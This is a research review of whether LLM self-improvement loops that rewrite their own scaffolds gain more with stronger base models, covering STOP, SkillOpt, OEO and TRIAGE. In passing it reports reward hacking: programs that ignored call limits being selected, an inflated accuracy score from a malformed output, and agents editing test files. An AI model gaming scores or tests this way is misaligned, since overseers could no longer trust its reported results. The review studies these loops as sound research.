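# Whether self-improvement loops get stronger as base language models improve

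## What a self-improvement loop is and how its strength can be measured

A self-improvement loop is a procedure that proposes changes to an AI system, tests them, keeps the better version and starts again from it. In loops built around large language models, the changes often don't alter the model. A language model only turns text into more text, so to repair a program or search a set of documents it also needs instructions, tools, somewhere to keep notes, and code that controls what happens after each reply. Together these form the scaffold, which many papers from 2026 call a harness. The trained network inside it is the base model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as the model's parameters plus a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and classifies methods by which of the two they change.

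A scaffold consists of text and code, and language models write both, so a model can rewrite the scaffold it runs in. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, reported a loop that improved performance with GPT-4 but reduced it with GPT-3.5, which suggests that a more capable base model makes the loop stronger. But "stronger" can mean several things, and whether the loop gets stronger depends largely on which meaning is used.

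The idea of machines improving machines is much older than language models. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine", and Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, called the expected result an intelligence explosion. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay on "seed AI", an AI designed to understand and modify itself, which Tom Cunningham quotes in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the phrase spread on social media in 2026 after the AI company Anthropic reported how much of its code its own model writes. The term is now used more loosely than Yudkowsky used it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies it to whole research arrangements of people,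 AI agents and automated tests, provided that each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for further improvement.

### One round of the loop

Each round begins with a model called the proposer (papers also call it the optimizer, the evolver or the meta-agent), which reads the record of earlier attempts and edits the scaffold. A target model then works through a set of tasks with the edited scaffold. An evaluator, such as a test suite that runs the target model's code, scores the results. If the edited scaffold scores higher than the old one, it replaces the old one in the next round. The proposer and the target may be the same base model or two different ones.

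In Meta-Harness, the system that *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) analyses, the proposer is a coding agent. It reads the code of earlier scaffolds, their scores and the traces of what the target model did, looks for the causes of failures and writes a revised version. The results of that version then join the record for the next proposal. A single edit can be small. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the flink-query task, on which Claude Opus 4.6 left out a filter for one type of event and scored 0.67. After a proposer added a written procedure to the scaffold, the same model scored 1.0.

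Write J(M, H) for the average score of base model M in scaffold H, taken over the tasks and over the chance variation between runs. The loop looks for a scaffold that raises J while M stays as it is, and the loop gain is the difference between the end and the start:

loop gain = J(M, H_end) − J(M, H_start)

The number means little without the model, the tasks and the budget that produced it.

A scaffold edit takes effect at once, and an engineer can undo it by restoring the old files. Retraining changes the model's parameters, which takes more time and computing power and alters the model's behaviour across tasks.

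Loops differ in how strict they are about keeping changes, so a gain of zero in one paper and a loss in another may reflect the same ability. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) reports a search with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The starting scaffold solved 70.8% of them. Ten rounds produced one candidate that matched this score and nine that scored between 64.0% and 69.7%. A loop that keeps only improvements records a gain of zero in such a case, while one that keeps every edit could end several points below its starting score with the same model and equally poor proposals.

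### Threshold, gradient or compounding

The claim that loops get stronger with better models can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

On the threshold reading, models below some level of capability gain nothing from a loop or get worse, while models above it improve. Results from one model on each side can suggest a threshold, but they fit a steady slope equally well. Telling the two apart requires several models close to the supposed threshold, and enough repeated runs of each to distinguish a small gain from none. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), weaker target models occasionally found a better scaffold, but their poorer runs often ended near zero or below. The paper infers that the search needs some minimum competence with tools. A researcher who ran each weak model only once might have seen a lucky run and concluded the opposite.

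The graded reading is the stronger claim that each step up in capability raises the loop gain. Testing it requires a series of models that span a wide range of capability, all run under the same conditions, and a measure of capability to order them by. The obvious measure is each model's score before the loop starts, which Lin and colleagues use. But this score is also subtracted when calculating the loop gain, so a model that happens to do badly on the first test looks both less capable and more improved. With few tasks or few runs, this alone can make weak models appear to gain more. Measuring capability on separate tasks avoids the problem.

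A self-improvement loop compounds if each improved system is also better at producing the next improvement. A score that rises every round does not establish this. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about repeated optimization in general. The score will also rise if an unchanged proposer keeps finding small repairs. A flattening score doesn't refute compounding either, since the easy repairs are made first and a better proposer may be left with harder ones.

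Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, gives a usable test. A new version of a system shows "positive recursive gain" if the old version helped to produce it and it can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Sunehag measures each improvement from the starting level of the system that makes it, because a version that already scores 68% will reach 70% easily just by starting close to it. Sunehag applies the term "recursive self-improvement" only if the gain recurs over successive generations.

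In practice, the test requires a comparison that many loop experiments lack. *Work Agents* (2026) proposes running the updated optimizer against a frozen copy of its predecessor on new challenges. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) calls for a similar comparison, with a common starting point and matched resources. It also separates three questions: whether a system acts better, whether a new procedure teaches better, and whether an improved improver improves itself. A positive answer to one does not imply a positive answer to the next. Zelikman and colleagues note that a program can get better at improving solutions to ordinary tasks without getting better at improving itself.

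A loop's design can rule out compounding from the start. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) sorts recent systems by whether the proposer and the target share a base model and whether the proposer runs on the scaffold it edits. If the proposer runs on a different scaffold, its edits help the target model but leave its own tools unchanged. Any gains the proposer makes from round to round must then come from the growing record of past attempts.

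Even a clean demonstration of compounding with one base model would leave open whether stronger models compound more. That takes the whole test again at several levels of capability. (Compounding can also run through the training of new models, where its strength depends on the return fraction: how much further progress one unit of progress in the base model causes by helping to build the next.)

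### The measure can decide the answer

In a hypothetical case, a loop raises the share of tasks solved from 20% to 30% for weak model A and from 60% to 72% for strong model B. For which model is the loop stronger?

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 10 | 12 |
| Rise relative to the starting score | 50% | 20% |
| Share of headroom gained | 12.5% | 30% |
| Factor by which the odds of success rose | 1.71 | 1.71 |

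Whether the stronger model's loop counts as stronger depends on how the gain is measured. Model A's score rose from 20 to 30 out of 100, and model B's rose from 60 to 72. Relative to the starting score, A gained more (50% against 20%). Relative to headroom, which is the distance from the starting score to the highest possible score, B gained more (12 of 40 points, or 30%, against 10 of 80, or 12.5%). The odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, rose by the same factor for both models, 12/7. A's odds went from 20/80 (0.25) to 30/70 (about 0.43), and B's went from 60/40 (1.5) to 72/28 (about 2.57).

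In published results, too, which model improves most depends on the measure. *Self-Harness* (2026) reports its largest relative gain, 132%, for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on AppWorld, a benchmark for agents. Its largest gain in points on the same benchmark was for GLM-5, which rose from 44.4% to 85.0%, a relative gain of about 91%. Lin and colleagues report results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, where the small model Qwen3-32B started at 3.6% and gained 4.4 points with its best proposer, while Opus 4.6 started at 74.2% and gained 2.6 points. Qwen3-32B improved more in points and in odds, which rose by a factor of about 2.3 against 1.15 for Opus. Opus improved more as a share of headroom, by about 10% against less than 5%.

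Percentage points are the natural measure for someone who wants tasks done, but they make gains look smaller near the ends of the scale. Suppose every model's loop multiplies its odds of success by 12/7. A model that starts at 5% then rises to about 8%, one that starts at 45% rises to about 58%, and one that starts at 95% rises to 97%. The gain in points grows and then shrinks as models improve, even though the effect on the odds is constant. A peak in the middle of a plot of point gains may therefore reflect a real difference between models or only the percentage scale. Share of headroom is biased too, because it counts every remaining failure as equally easy to fix, when the tasks a strong model still fails are likely to be the hard ones.

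Nominal headroom, the share of tasks a model still fails, can also overstate how much any scaffold could improve its score. *Task-CoEvolve* attributes its failed search with DeepSeek-V4-Flash to a lack of room for improvement, although the model was failing 26 of 89 tasks. That explanation holds only if no change of scaffold would have let the model solve those tasks. Ten candidates from one search are weak evidence of that, since a longer search or a better proposer might have found an improvement.

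An average score also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of improvement. A model may become more reliable at a task, going from three successes in ten attempts to six, or it may solve a task it had never solved in many attempts. Both raise J. *Elicitation or Expansion?* separates them by running each scaffold repeatedly and counting how many tasks the model solves at least once in k attempts, a measure called pass@k. If the single-attempt score rises but pass@k for large k stays flat, the loop has mostly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already solve.

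No measure is correct for every purpose. If a paper reports the starting and final scores, readers can compute most of the measures themselves. A ranking of models that holds whether gains are measured in points, headroom or odds deserves more trust than one that depends on which measure is used.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Even with the measure settled, a difference in loop gain between two models may come from something other than the models. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents*, Xue and Yang (2026) compare methods under an "optimization contract", a list of what they hold constant: the objective, the starting instructions, the target model, the data the optimizer may use, the permitted operations, the budget, a frozen evaluator, and a sealed set of tasks for the final score. A comparison of models can use most of the same list, but only the model under study should change.

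Comparisons must use the same tasks because headroom depends on the tasks. The final tasks must also be separate from those used to choose the scaffold. A loop that keeps the best of many candidates favours those that were lucky on the selection tasks, so part of the apparent gain disappears on new tasks.

Comparisons between models depend on how the budget is set. Equal numbers of rounds favour the more expensive model, while equal spending gives the cheaper one more attempts. *Beyond Prompts* found that GPT-5.4-mini matched the average gain of the larger GPT-5.4 on BFCL, a test of tool use, at roughly a fifth of the cost, so the two tie by rounds but the smaller model is far ahead by spending. Tokens should also be counted separately for the optimizer and the target model. Xue and Yang's own method used a median of about a third of the budget for running the target model, but in three of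 eight settings it slightly exceeded the reference budget for the optimizer.

A shared scaffold makes results comparable, but it may suit one model better than another. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) tested models as proposers inside different harnesses. On GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, more capable models appeared more sensitive to the choice of harness when only the shared harnesses were compared. The pattern disappeared when the comparison included each model's native harness, the one its developer built for it. A careful study would therefore use a common scaffold for the main result and check that result with a second scaffold.

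The evaluator needs to stay the same because, if the model under test also grades the work, changing the model changes the grading standard. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites the system MASS, which uses its updated model to do the tasks, propose changes and evaluate them. A better result after two cycles could come from the model's effect in any of those roles.

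The same confusion arises with just a proposer and a target. Suppose a loop gains 2 points with a weak model in both roles and 9 with a strong model in both. These two results can't show whether the strong model is better at improving scaffolds or at using them. Telling these apart requires testing mixed pairings. If a weak proposer with a strong target already gains 8 points, nearly all of the difference comes from the target's ability to use a better scaffold, and paying for a stronger proposer would add only one point.

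Lin and colleagues build their experiment on that idea. They write the gain as a function of two models, a proposer and a target, and define two abilities from it. A proposer's "harness-updating" ability is the average gain it brings to a fixed set of target models. A target's "harness-benefit" is the largest gain it gets from a fixed set of proposers. Using the largest gain inflates harness-benefit a little, since the best of several noisy results tends to include some luck. Pairing different models also can't replace testing a model on its own scaffold, because it might write instructions that suit the way it works or miss faults that another model would catch. A full grid includes both kinds of pairing.

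## The Self-Taught Optimizer: gains with GPT-4, losses with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), the loop behind the 2023 result with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, always uses the same base model to rewrite the scaffold and to do the tasks with it. Zelikman and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a language model could improve the code that calls it. Their comparison with weaker models was designed as a follow-up to the GPT-4 experiment.

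### How the improver rewrites itself

The scaffold in STOP is a short Python program, the improver. It takes a task's scoring function u (its utility), a current solution s and a language model L, and returns a new solution s′:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

The solutions are programs as well, so an improver is code that uses a language model to rewrite other code. The researchers wrote the first improver, the seed improver I_0, by hand. It shows the model the current solution and a description of the scoring function, asks for several better versions, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring one.

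To compare improvers, STOP needs a score for them too. It gives an improver a set D of n downstream tasks, lets it improve the starting solution of each, and averages the scores of the results. This average is the meta-utility:

û(I) = (1/n) × Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D

An improver is a program with a score, which is exactly the kind of thing an improver takes as input. In round t, STOP therefore runs the previous improver on its own source code, with the meta-utility as the scoring function:

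I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

In the first round, I_0 prompts the model for better versions of I_0. It tests each candidate by having that candidate improve solutions to the downstream tasks, and returns the best one as I_1. In the second round, I_1 looks for better versions of itself, using whatever search strategy the model wrote into it.

When the model rewrites the improver, its input shows that the score is an average over tasks but doesn't include the tasks themselves. Because the model can't tailor the improver to a particular task, any gain has to come from a better general method of searching for solutions.

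A round takes many model calls because every score requires running a candidate improver in full. The code in the paper's appendix allows 25 evaluations of the meta-utility per round. Each evaluation covers five copies of the task, and each copy allows up to five model calls with up to five samples per call. That makes at most 3,125 samples, close to the paper's figure of about 3,000 GPT-4 calls per round in each run.

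### The parity test

The main test was a problem called learning parity with noise. Each instance has a hidden subset of the positions in a 10-bit string. A string's label is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. A solution receives 100 labelled strings, each with a 5% chance of being mislabelled, and has two seconds to predict the labels of 20 new strings. Random guessing scores about 50%. Ten bits allow only 1,024 subsets, so a program that checked all of them against the training labels would nearly always find the right one and could score almost 100%.

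During the search, a solution's utility was its average accuracy over 20 instances. The set D held five identical copies of this task, which averaged out some of the chance variation in the model's replies. The researchers then tested each round's improver on 50 instances not used in the search. They ran the whole loop five times with GPT-4 and 25 times with GPT-3.5.

With GPT-4, the mean held-out score started at 61% and rose over one to three rounds, although individual runs did not always improve. With GPT-3.5, it started at 65% and fell, and only three of 25 runs (12%) gained 3% or more. The score also fell with Mixtral, an open-weights model, but more gradually. GPT-4's seed improver scored between two baselines without self-improvement, which scored 57.7% and 64.2%, so its successors had to gain more than three points to beat the better baseline.

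STOP's comparison of the seed improver with its successors is sounder than most in this literature. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) checked 20 established works on self-improvement and found that only STOP ran an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points. They code its result as "mixed" and cite the plot showing both GPT-4's rise and GPT-3.5's fall.

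For GPT-4, there is fair evidence that the later improvers were better at improving parity programs, but this doesn't establish whether they were also better at improving improvers. Testing that would require giving I_0 and I_3 the same improver to rewrite and comparing the results.

### What GPT-4 changed

GPT-4 most often proposed beam search, which keeps the best few candidates and tries to improve each one. It also proposed genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate candidates, and simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate early on so that the search doesn't get stuck. This version of GPT-4 had training data up to September 2021, before researchers published Tree of Thoughts, the best-known beam-search scaffold.

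Many of GPT-4's proposals were poor. Some of its genetic algorithms, for example, mutated programs by changing characters at random, which almost always breaks them. But GPT-4 evidently wrote enough working candidates that the selection step had good ones to choose from.

The edits also tended to get smaller. After the first rounds, GPT-4 mostly refined the existing idea, for instance by storing scores for reuse or adjusting how varied the samples were over time. There were exceptions, such as a ten-round run in which a new strategy, alternating between bold and cautious sampling, appeared in round seven.

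To see whether an improver trained on parity was any good elsewhere, Zelikman and colleagues took one from a four-round run and applied it, still with GPT-4, to five new tasks:

| Task | Starting solution | After seed improver | After improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance (a programming-contest puzzle) | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Modified quadratic assignment (placing facilities at locations) | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
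| 3SAT (finding true/false values that satisfy many three-part conditions) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut (splitting a network to maximize the weight of the cut links) | 0 | 587.2 | 742.7 |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improved improver did better on all five tasks, though only barely on quadratic assignment. Luck on the parity instances is unlikely to explain the gains, since these tasks are different from parity. But the researchers chose one of their better improvers for this test, so the table shows what a good run can produce, not a typical one. There is also no equivalent table for GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, so this test can't show whether loops get stronger with better models.

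Some of the improver's gain may come from drawing more candidates, and more varied ones, within the allowed budget. Its source code samples candidates at three temperatures (the setting that controls how varied a model's output is) and returns the best of everything it has drawn. A later finding gives this explanation some support. According to *Dalek* (2026), which describes a machine for building agents and reviews earlier loops, automatic scaffold evolution does not consistently beat simple test-time scaling when both have the same budget. Test-time scaling means spending more computation on each task, for example by sampling more answers.

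### How a loop that picks the best candidate can get worse

STOP's performance declined with GPT-3.5 even though every improver is supposed to return the best candidate it finds. This is partly because the update formula replaces the old improver with the new one whatever its score. The algorithm doesn't check whether I_t beats I_{t−1} or revert if it doesn't. The improver's own code determines whether the old version is compared with the new candidates. The improver in the transfer test, for example, chooses only among newly generated candidates.

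Suppose the current improver scores 65% and the model writes five replacements that score 20%, 35%, 48%, 50% and 58%. The loop picks the best of the five, so the next round runs with an improver that scores seven points lower. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that any attempt at improvement may lower performance and that the loss can lead to further losses.

How often this happens depends on how many of the model's candidates are bad. GPT-3.5 generally had sensible ideas, such as genetic algorithms and local search, but its code for them was too simple or wrong. The researchers also saw two kinds of failure with GPT-3.5 that they did not see with GPT-4.

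Some of GPT-3.5's strategies did not harm the downstream solution but damaged the improver. One replaced strings at random, with a low probability for each line. If that probability is 1%, a 10-line solution has about a 90% chance of staying unchanged, while a 60-line improver has only about a 55% chance. The meta-utility does not detect this damage because it scores an improver on the short parity programs. The damage appears a round later, when the improver rewrites its own longer code.

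In other runs, most candidates made solutions worse, so the winner was an improver that accidentally returned its input unchanged. Such an improver also returns itself unchanged when STOP runs it on its own code, so I_{t+1} equals I_t and the run can't recover. Its score on the parity task is the starting solution's score.

Mixtral was poor at improving parity solutions from the start. It reworded a prompt, improved the documentation and stored scores, and these small edits to the improver were mostly harmless. That explains why its performance declined more slowly than GPT-3.5's, but it also shows that small, safe edits are not enough to produce gains.

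A loop can also decline because its measurements are noisy, even if it keeps a change only when the score rises. Hu and Tang (2026) calculate the size of this effect in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. A candidate that is truly worse than the current version by one standard error of the measurement still has a 16% chance of scoring higher, and when it does, it looks about half a standard error better. If nearly all proposals do slight harm and each round uses fresh test items, true performance drifts down while every accepted change appears to be an improvement.

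STOP is exposed to such errors because each meta-utility score rests on only five attempts by the model, but noise probably does not explain most of GPT-3.5's decline. Hu and Tang saw true performance fall in exploratory runs but did not reproduce the fall in pre-registered ones. They did confirm that a loop's own scores overstate its performance, and that small test sets make this much worse. When a loop chose its versions on only 16 items, its final score was 13 to 20 points too high, compared with 1 to 5 points with 256 items. STOP's held-out instances guard against this overstatement, and the broken code that the STOP researchers describe explains the decline more directly.

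The scoring function can also be faulty. An early version of the parity score counted matches between predictions and labels and divided by the number of test strings. GPT-4 wrote code that returned its predictions in an unexpected array shape, which produced a reported accuracy of more than 1000%. For example, comparing a column of 20 predictions with a row of 20 labels makes 400 comparisons, and if half match, dividing 200 by 20 gives 1000%. Similarly, when the researchers did not strictly enforce the limits on model calls, programs that ignored the limits scored better and the improver selected them. A stronger model does not prevent this, because the search rewards whatever raises the score.

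### How much three models can show

STOP suggests that a loop needs a sufficiently capable model, but three models and one main task are weak evidence for this and too little to distinguish a threshold from a gradual slope. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that research on emergent abilities, which appear abruptly as models grow, may explain part of the difference between the models. The works they cite for this include "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?"

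If capability means the score before the loop begins, GPT-3.5 was the more capable model, at 65% against GPT-4's 61%. The researchers attribute this mainly to GPT-4's more complex solutions, which often ran out of time; one trained a neural network for a thousand passes over the data. A better search could avoid this problem fairly easily by drawing more candidates and keeping one that finished in time, so some of GPT-4's gain may come from fewer timeouts. That would not explain why GPT-3.5 got worse.

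The seed improver also suited GPT-4, because the researchers tried several versions of its prompt and kept the one that drew the most novel proposals from GPT-4. The prompt tells the model to "be as creative as you can under the constraints", which is risky advice for a model that can't implement its ideas. GPT-3.5 might have done better with a prompt that asked for small, safe repairs. Mixtral's results are some evidence against this, since it made small changes anyway and still got worse, but settling the question would require running the loop with other seed improvers.

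The most serious problem for the inference is that L stands for the same model throughout the formulas, so replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 changes both the proposer and the target. Some failures, such as broken improver code, come from the proposer, and others, such as Mixtral's poor parity solutions, come from the target. Running GPT-4's best improver with GPT-3.5 inside it would have helped to separate the two, and later studies do vary the proposer alone. The decline can't come from GPT-3.5 grading its own work badly, because the evaluator runs the code and counts correct predictions for every model.

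Another weakness is the small number of runs. GPT-4's curve averages only five runs, with error bars of one standard error. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, error bars of that width around a five-run mean contain the true mean only about 63% of the time. The GPT-3.5 result is firmer because it comes from 25 runs. If 12% of runs succeed, there is a 53% chance of seeing no successes in only five runs.

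Zelikman and colleagues write in their list of limitations that stronger scaffolds and a larger budget might in principle overcome some of the limits of weaker models. The 12% success rate gives this some support. At that rate, eighteen independent runs have a 90% chance of including at least one that gains 3% or more. A user with a cheap model could do that many runs and keep the best result, provided that a fresh set of tasks confirmed it, since some of the three successes may have been lucky scores. By this standard GPT-3.5 could make improvements, but unreliably, and the practical difference between it and GPT-4 was partly the cost per success.

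### Related tests with newer models

In 2023 the researchers thought STOP was unlikely to work consistently with any open model of the time, and they hoped to learn how it would behave as more models reached GPT-4's level. *Dalek* still cites their result, saying that performance rises with GPT-4 and falls with weaker models, but it omits the run counts and starting scores. The seed prompt in *Generalizable Heuristic Generation Through LLMs with Meta-Optimization* (2025), a method for designing search algorithms, is close to STOP's wording. Several experiments from 2026 test related questions with newer models, but each changes the design too much to count as a repetition.

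The first rewrite is often easy, even for small models. Hu and Tang had Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters rewrite their own instructions, starting from a single sentence. On TREC, a question-classification task, 75% to 100% of first-round rewrites did better than the original on held-out items. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals across their settings were improvements, and using stronger proposers made little difference. So the minimum capability for a useful loop, if there is one, depends on what the loop edits and how good the starting version is. Extending a one-sentence instruction is much easier than rewriting a program that has to rewrite itself, and STOP's failures with GPT-3.5 may reflect the difficulty of the second task more than a general limit on self-improvement.

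Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku come closer to STOP's contrast between a strong and a weak model. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) ran both through the same multi-round coding loop on software-repair tasks, with 1,650 runs in all. Sonnet solved 71% to 75% of the tasks and Haiku 29% to 38%, counting only repairs that passed every test. The average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029 for Sonnet, and from 0.097 to 0.036 and then 0.033 for Haiku. Both models improved, and Sonnet gained more at first, but their gains were about equal by the last of these rounds. The loop stopped as soon as a task was solved, so later rounds include only the tasks that were still unsolved. This could explain part of the decline in gains, and it affects the two models differently because Sonnet solves more tasks early.

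Among newer models, too, success at self-improvement does not consistently follow capability. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models rewrote their own prompts, and blind comparisons tested each new version against its predecessor. The new version won 7 of 10 comparisons for Claude Opus 4.5, 3 of 18 for GPT-5.1 and none of 20 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o is the oldest and weakest of the three, so its result fits the usual reading of STOP. But GPT-5.1 belongs to the same generation as Opus 4.5 and did far worse. Most of the wins for Opus came from its first change, so the test provides little evidence about long loops. In 631 notes explaining their decisions, none of the models considered that a difference between two versions might be due to chance.

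STOP lacks a control in which the seed improver does the rewriting in every round. *SelfSearch* (2026) includes such a control for agents that edit their own code. The original agent makes every revision, instead of each revised agent making the next one, and the edited code still carries forward. Holding the improver fixed lowered the average success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 1.7 points with a GPT model and by 2.9 points with a DeepSeek model. Removing the records of earlier attempts lowered it by similar amounts, 2.1 points with the GPT model and 2.9 with the DeepSeek model. With the GPT model, one of the search lineages did slightly better when the original agent made all the changes.

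## How the gain depends on the model that proposes the changes

Xue and Yang measured what a better proposer adds by changing only the proposer and keeping the target model fixed. The target was the small model Qwen3.5-4B, and the proposers were Qwen3.5-4B itself, the larger Qwen3.5-27B, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three. The benefit of a better proposer depended heavily on which of two kinds of loop it was used in.

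### A fixed pipeline and a process the proposer organises

In both loops, the proposer edits a "skill", a document of instructions that the target model uses when working on a task. The loops differ in what controls the editing process.

SkillOpt follows a schedule that its designers fixed, so the proposer never chooses the next step. The target model attempts a batch of tasks, and the proposer diagnoses the successes and the failures separately. The proposer then suggests changes through a limited set of patch operations, so it can't replace the whole skill document at once. The software tests the patched skill on validation tasks, keeps it only if the score rises, and records the edits it rejected.

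Open-Ended Optimization (OEO) has no such schedule. On each turn the proposer receives the current skill, the evidence so far, the saved versions and the remaining budget, and it picks one action: inspect evidence, run the target model on some tasks, revise the skill, select a saved version or stop. The software only checks that the action obeys the rules and carries it out, so the proposer has to decide which failures to read, whether an edit needs testing, and when to abandon an idea.

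Xue and Yang ran the comparison on LiveMath, a set of 124 hard mathematics questions, and SearchQA, a set of 1,400 questions to be answered from search-engine text. The scores below are for Qwen3.5-4B on questions withheld from both loops during the search.

| Task | Loop | Start | Proposer Qwen3.5-4B | Proposer Qwen3.5-27B | Proposer GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath | SkillOpt | 30.65% | 55.65% | 58.87% | 61.29% |
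| LiveMath | OEO | 30.65% | blocked | 49.19% | 65.32% |
| SearchQA | SkillOpt | 66.93% | 65.79% | 71.57% | 72.21% |
| SearchQA | OEO | 66.93% | blocked | 68.07% | 75.14% |

With SkillOpt on LiveMath, the choice of proposer hardly mattered. The target, a very small model with 4B parameters, answered 38 questions correctly at the start and 69, 73 or 76 afterwards, depending on the proposer. When it proposed the changes to its own instructions, which is self-improvement in the strict sense, it gained about 82% as much as it did with GPT-5.5 as the proposer.

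On SearchQA, the pipeline didn't make every proposer useful. The 4B model's edits lowered the score by 1.1 points (16 of 1,400 questions, which could easily be chance), while the 27B model's edits raised it by 4.6 points with the same pipeline. Replacing the 27B model with GPT-5.5 added only 0.6 points more.

The same proposers' results differed much more in OEO. The 4B model never produced an action that the software could execute, so it never ran the target model. Replacing the 27B model with GPT-5.5 raised the final score by 16.1 points on LiveMath and 7.1 on SearchQA, compared with 2.4 and 0.6 points in SkillOpt. A researcher could have concluded from SkillOpt alone that proposers above a modest level are interchangeable, or from OEO alone that the proposer is decisive.

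Much of OEO's steeper rise, however, comes from making up for the 27B model's losses when it organised its own search. On LiveMath, that model did 9.7 points worse in OEO than in SkillOpt, which accounts for more than half of the 16.1 points that GPT-5.5 added. A fairer comparison uses each proposer's better loop. In order from the weakest proposer to the strongest, the gains are then 25.0, 28.2 and 34.7 points on LiveMath, and −1.1, 4.6 and 8.2 on SearchQA. Taking the better of two results slightly inflates the gains for the two stronger proposers, since the 4B model has only one result per task. Better proposers still gain more on both tasks, but the increase is smaller than in OEO alone.

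### Why a free process is hard on weaker proposers

"Blocked" means that the 4B model failed to use the interface correctly, since Xue and Yang counted invalid actions as failures instead of repairing them. The model could evidently propose some useful changes to instructions, because its edits added 25 points on LiveMath when SkillOpt handled the control sequence. An interface that corrected malformed actions or offered a menu might have let it start, but what it would have scored is unknown.

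The 27B model could operate the interface but still did worse in OEO than in SkillOpt. This may be because a revision in OEO takes effect immediately, even if it is untested. The proposer can go back to an earlier version, but if it never selects a saved one, the latest version goes to the final test. SkillOpt tests every edit and rejects those that don't help. The Self-Taught Optimizer, like OEO, had no such check, and weaker models did poorly there too.

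The edit histories fit this explanation but don't prove it. In all eight settings where Xue and Yang compared the two loops with GPT-5.5 as proposer, OEO's largest single edit was bigger than SkillOpt's, and OEO later rewrote more of its own changes. OEO still finished ahead of SkillOpt in seven settings and level in the eighth. A model with worse judgement would take a greater risk by making such large edits. But the analysis covers only GPT-5.5's runs, so it doesn't show where the 27B model went wrong.

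The budget is also a problem. SkillOpt kept its full allowance with every proposer, but Xue and Yang capped the weaker proposers in OEO at the number of tokens GPT-5.5 had used there. GPT-5.5 typically used only about a third of SkillOpt's allowance for running the target model. A weaker proposer probably needs more trials to find the same improvement, so a cap based on GPT-5.5's usage puts it at a disadvantage. Some of the 27B model's shortfall may come from having too few trials. Rerunning it with SkillOpt's full allowance would be a simple way to test this.

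Each score also comes from a single run of the loop, so the results don't show whether a second run with the same proposer would produce an equally good skill. With 124 questions, the difference between two LiveMath scores has a standard error of roughly 6 points if the scores vary independently. The gap between the weakest and strongest proposers is 5.6 points in SkillOpt, which is less than one standard error, and 16.1 points in OEO, which is well over two. On SearchQA the standard error is under 2 points, so OEO's 7.1-point rise is fairly strong evidence that the two finished skills differ.

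One more control helps explain why the 4B model did so well on LiveMath. Xue and Yang asked GPT-5.5 to rewrite the starting skill once, without seeing any examples or running the target model. This raised Qwen3.5-4B's score on SearchQA by 2.1 points, about a quarter of OEO's gain, but lowered its LiveMath score from 30.65% to 27.42%. GPT-5.5's general knowledge therefore could not replace evidence of the target model's failures, which SkillOpt collects for any proposer. On LiveMath, the most useful information may have been easy to see once SkillOpt had collected it.

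### A 20-billion-parameter proposer level with Claude Sonnet

Repairing software gives a similar result to SkillOpt on LiveMath. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, built a loop called TRIAGE and tested it on bugs in eight programming languages. For most of their experiments they used one model in both roles. In a single setting, the language Go with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the target, they changed the proposer:

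| Proposer | Go tasks solved by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|
| None (starting scaffold) | 18.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.6% |

The small model achieved 92% of Claude Sonnet's gain. Yang and colleagues conclude that a proposer needs a minimum ability to follow the format and write valid edits, but above that level the structure of the loop matters more than the model.

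The measurement is too rough to support the second half of that conclusion. When Yang and colleagues resampled the results, the standard deviation was 9.2 points for the 33.3% score and 7.5 points for the gain over the starting scaffold, so a real ten-point difference between two proposers could be missed. The test set also looks smaller than the 50 tasks per language that the paper describes. The scores 18.5% and 33.3% equal 10 and 18 successes out of 54, which would be three attempts at each of 18 tasks. The other two scores don't match any whole number of successes out of 54, so the proposers may not all have been scored on the same set of attempts.

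The result is still plausible, because TRIAGE handles much of the proposer's task. After each failed attempt, ordinary software uses fixed rules to classify the failure, for example as one where the target model edited a test file, the project never compiled, or the attempt ran out of budget. The proposer's model also reads the logs and writes a diagnosis. The proposer then receives the leading cause, the supporting evidence, the verdicts on earlier edits and a table suggesting which part of the scaffold to change. It may change at most two parts per round. If every new version does worse than the starting scaffold on the development tasks, the loop returns the starting scaffold.

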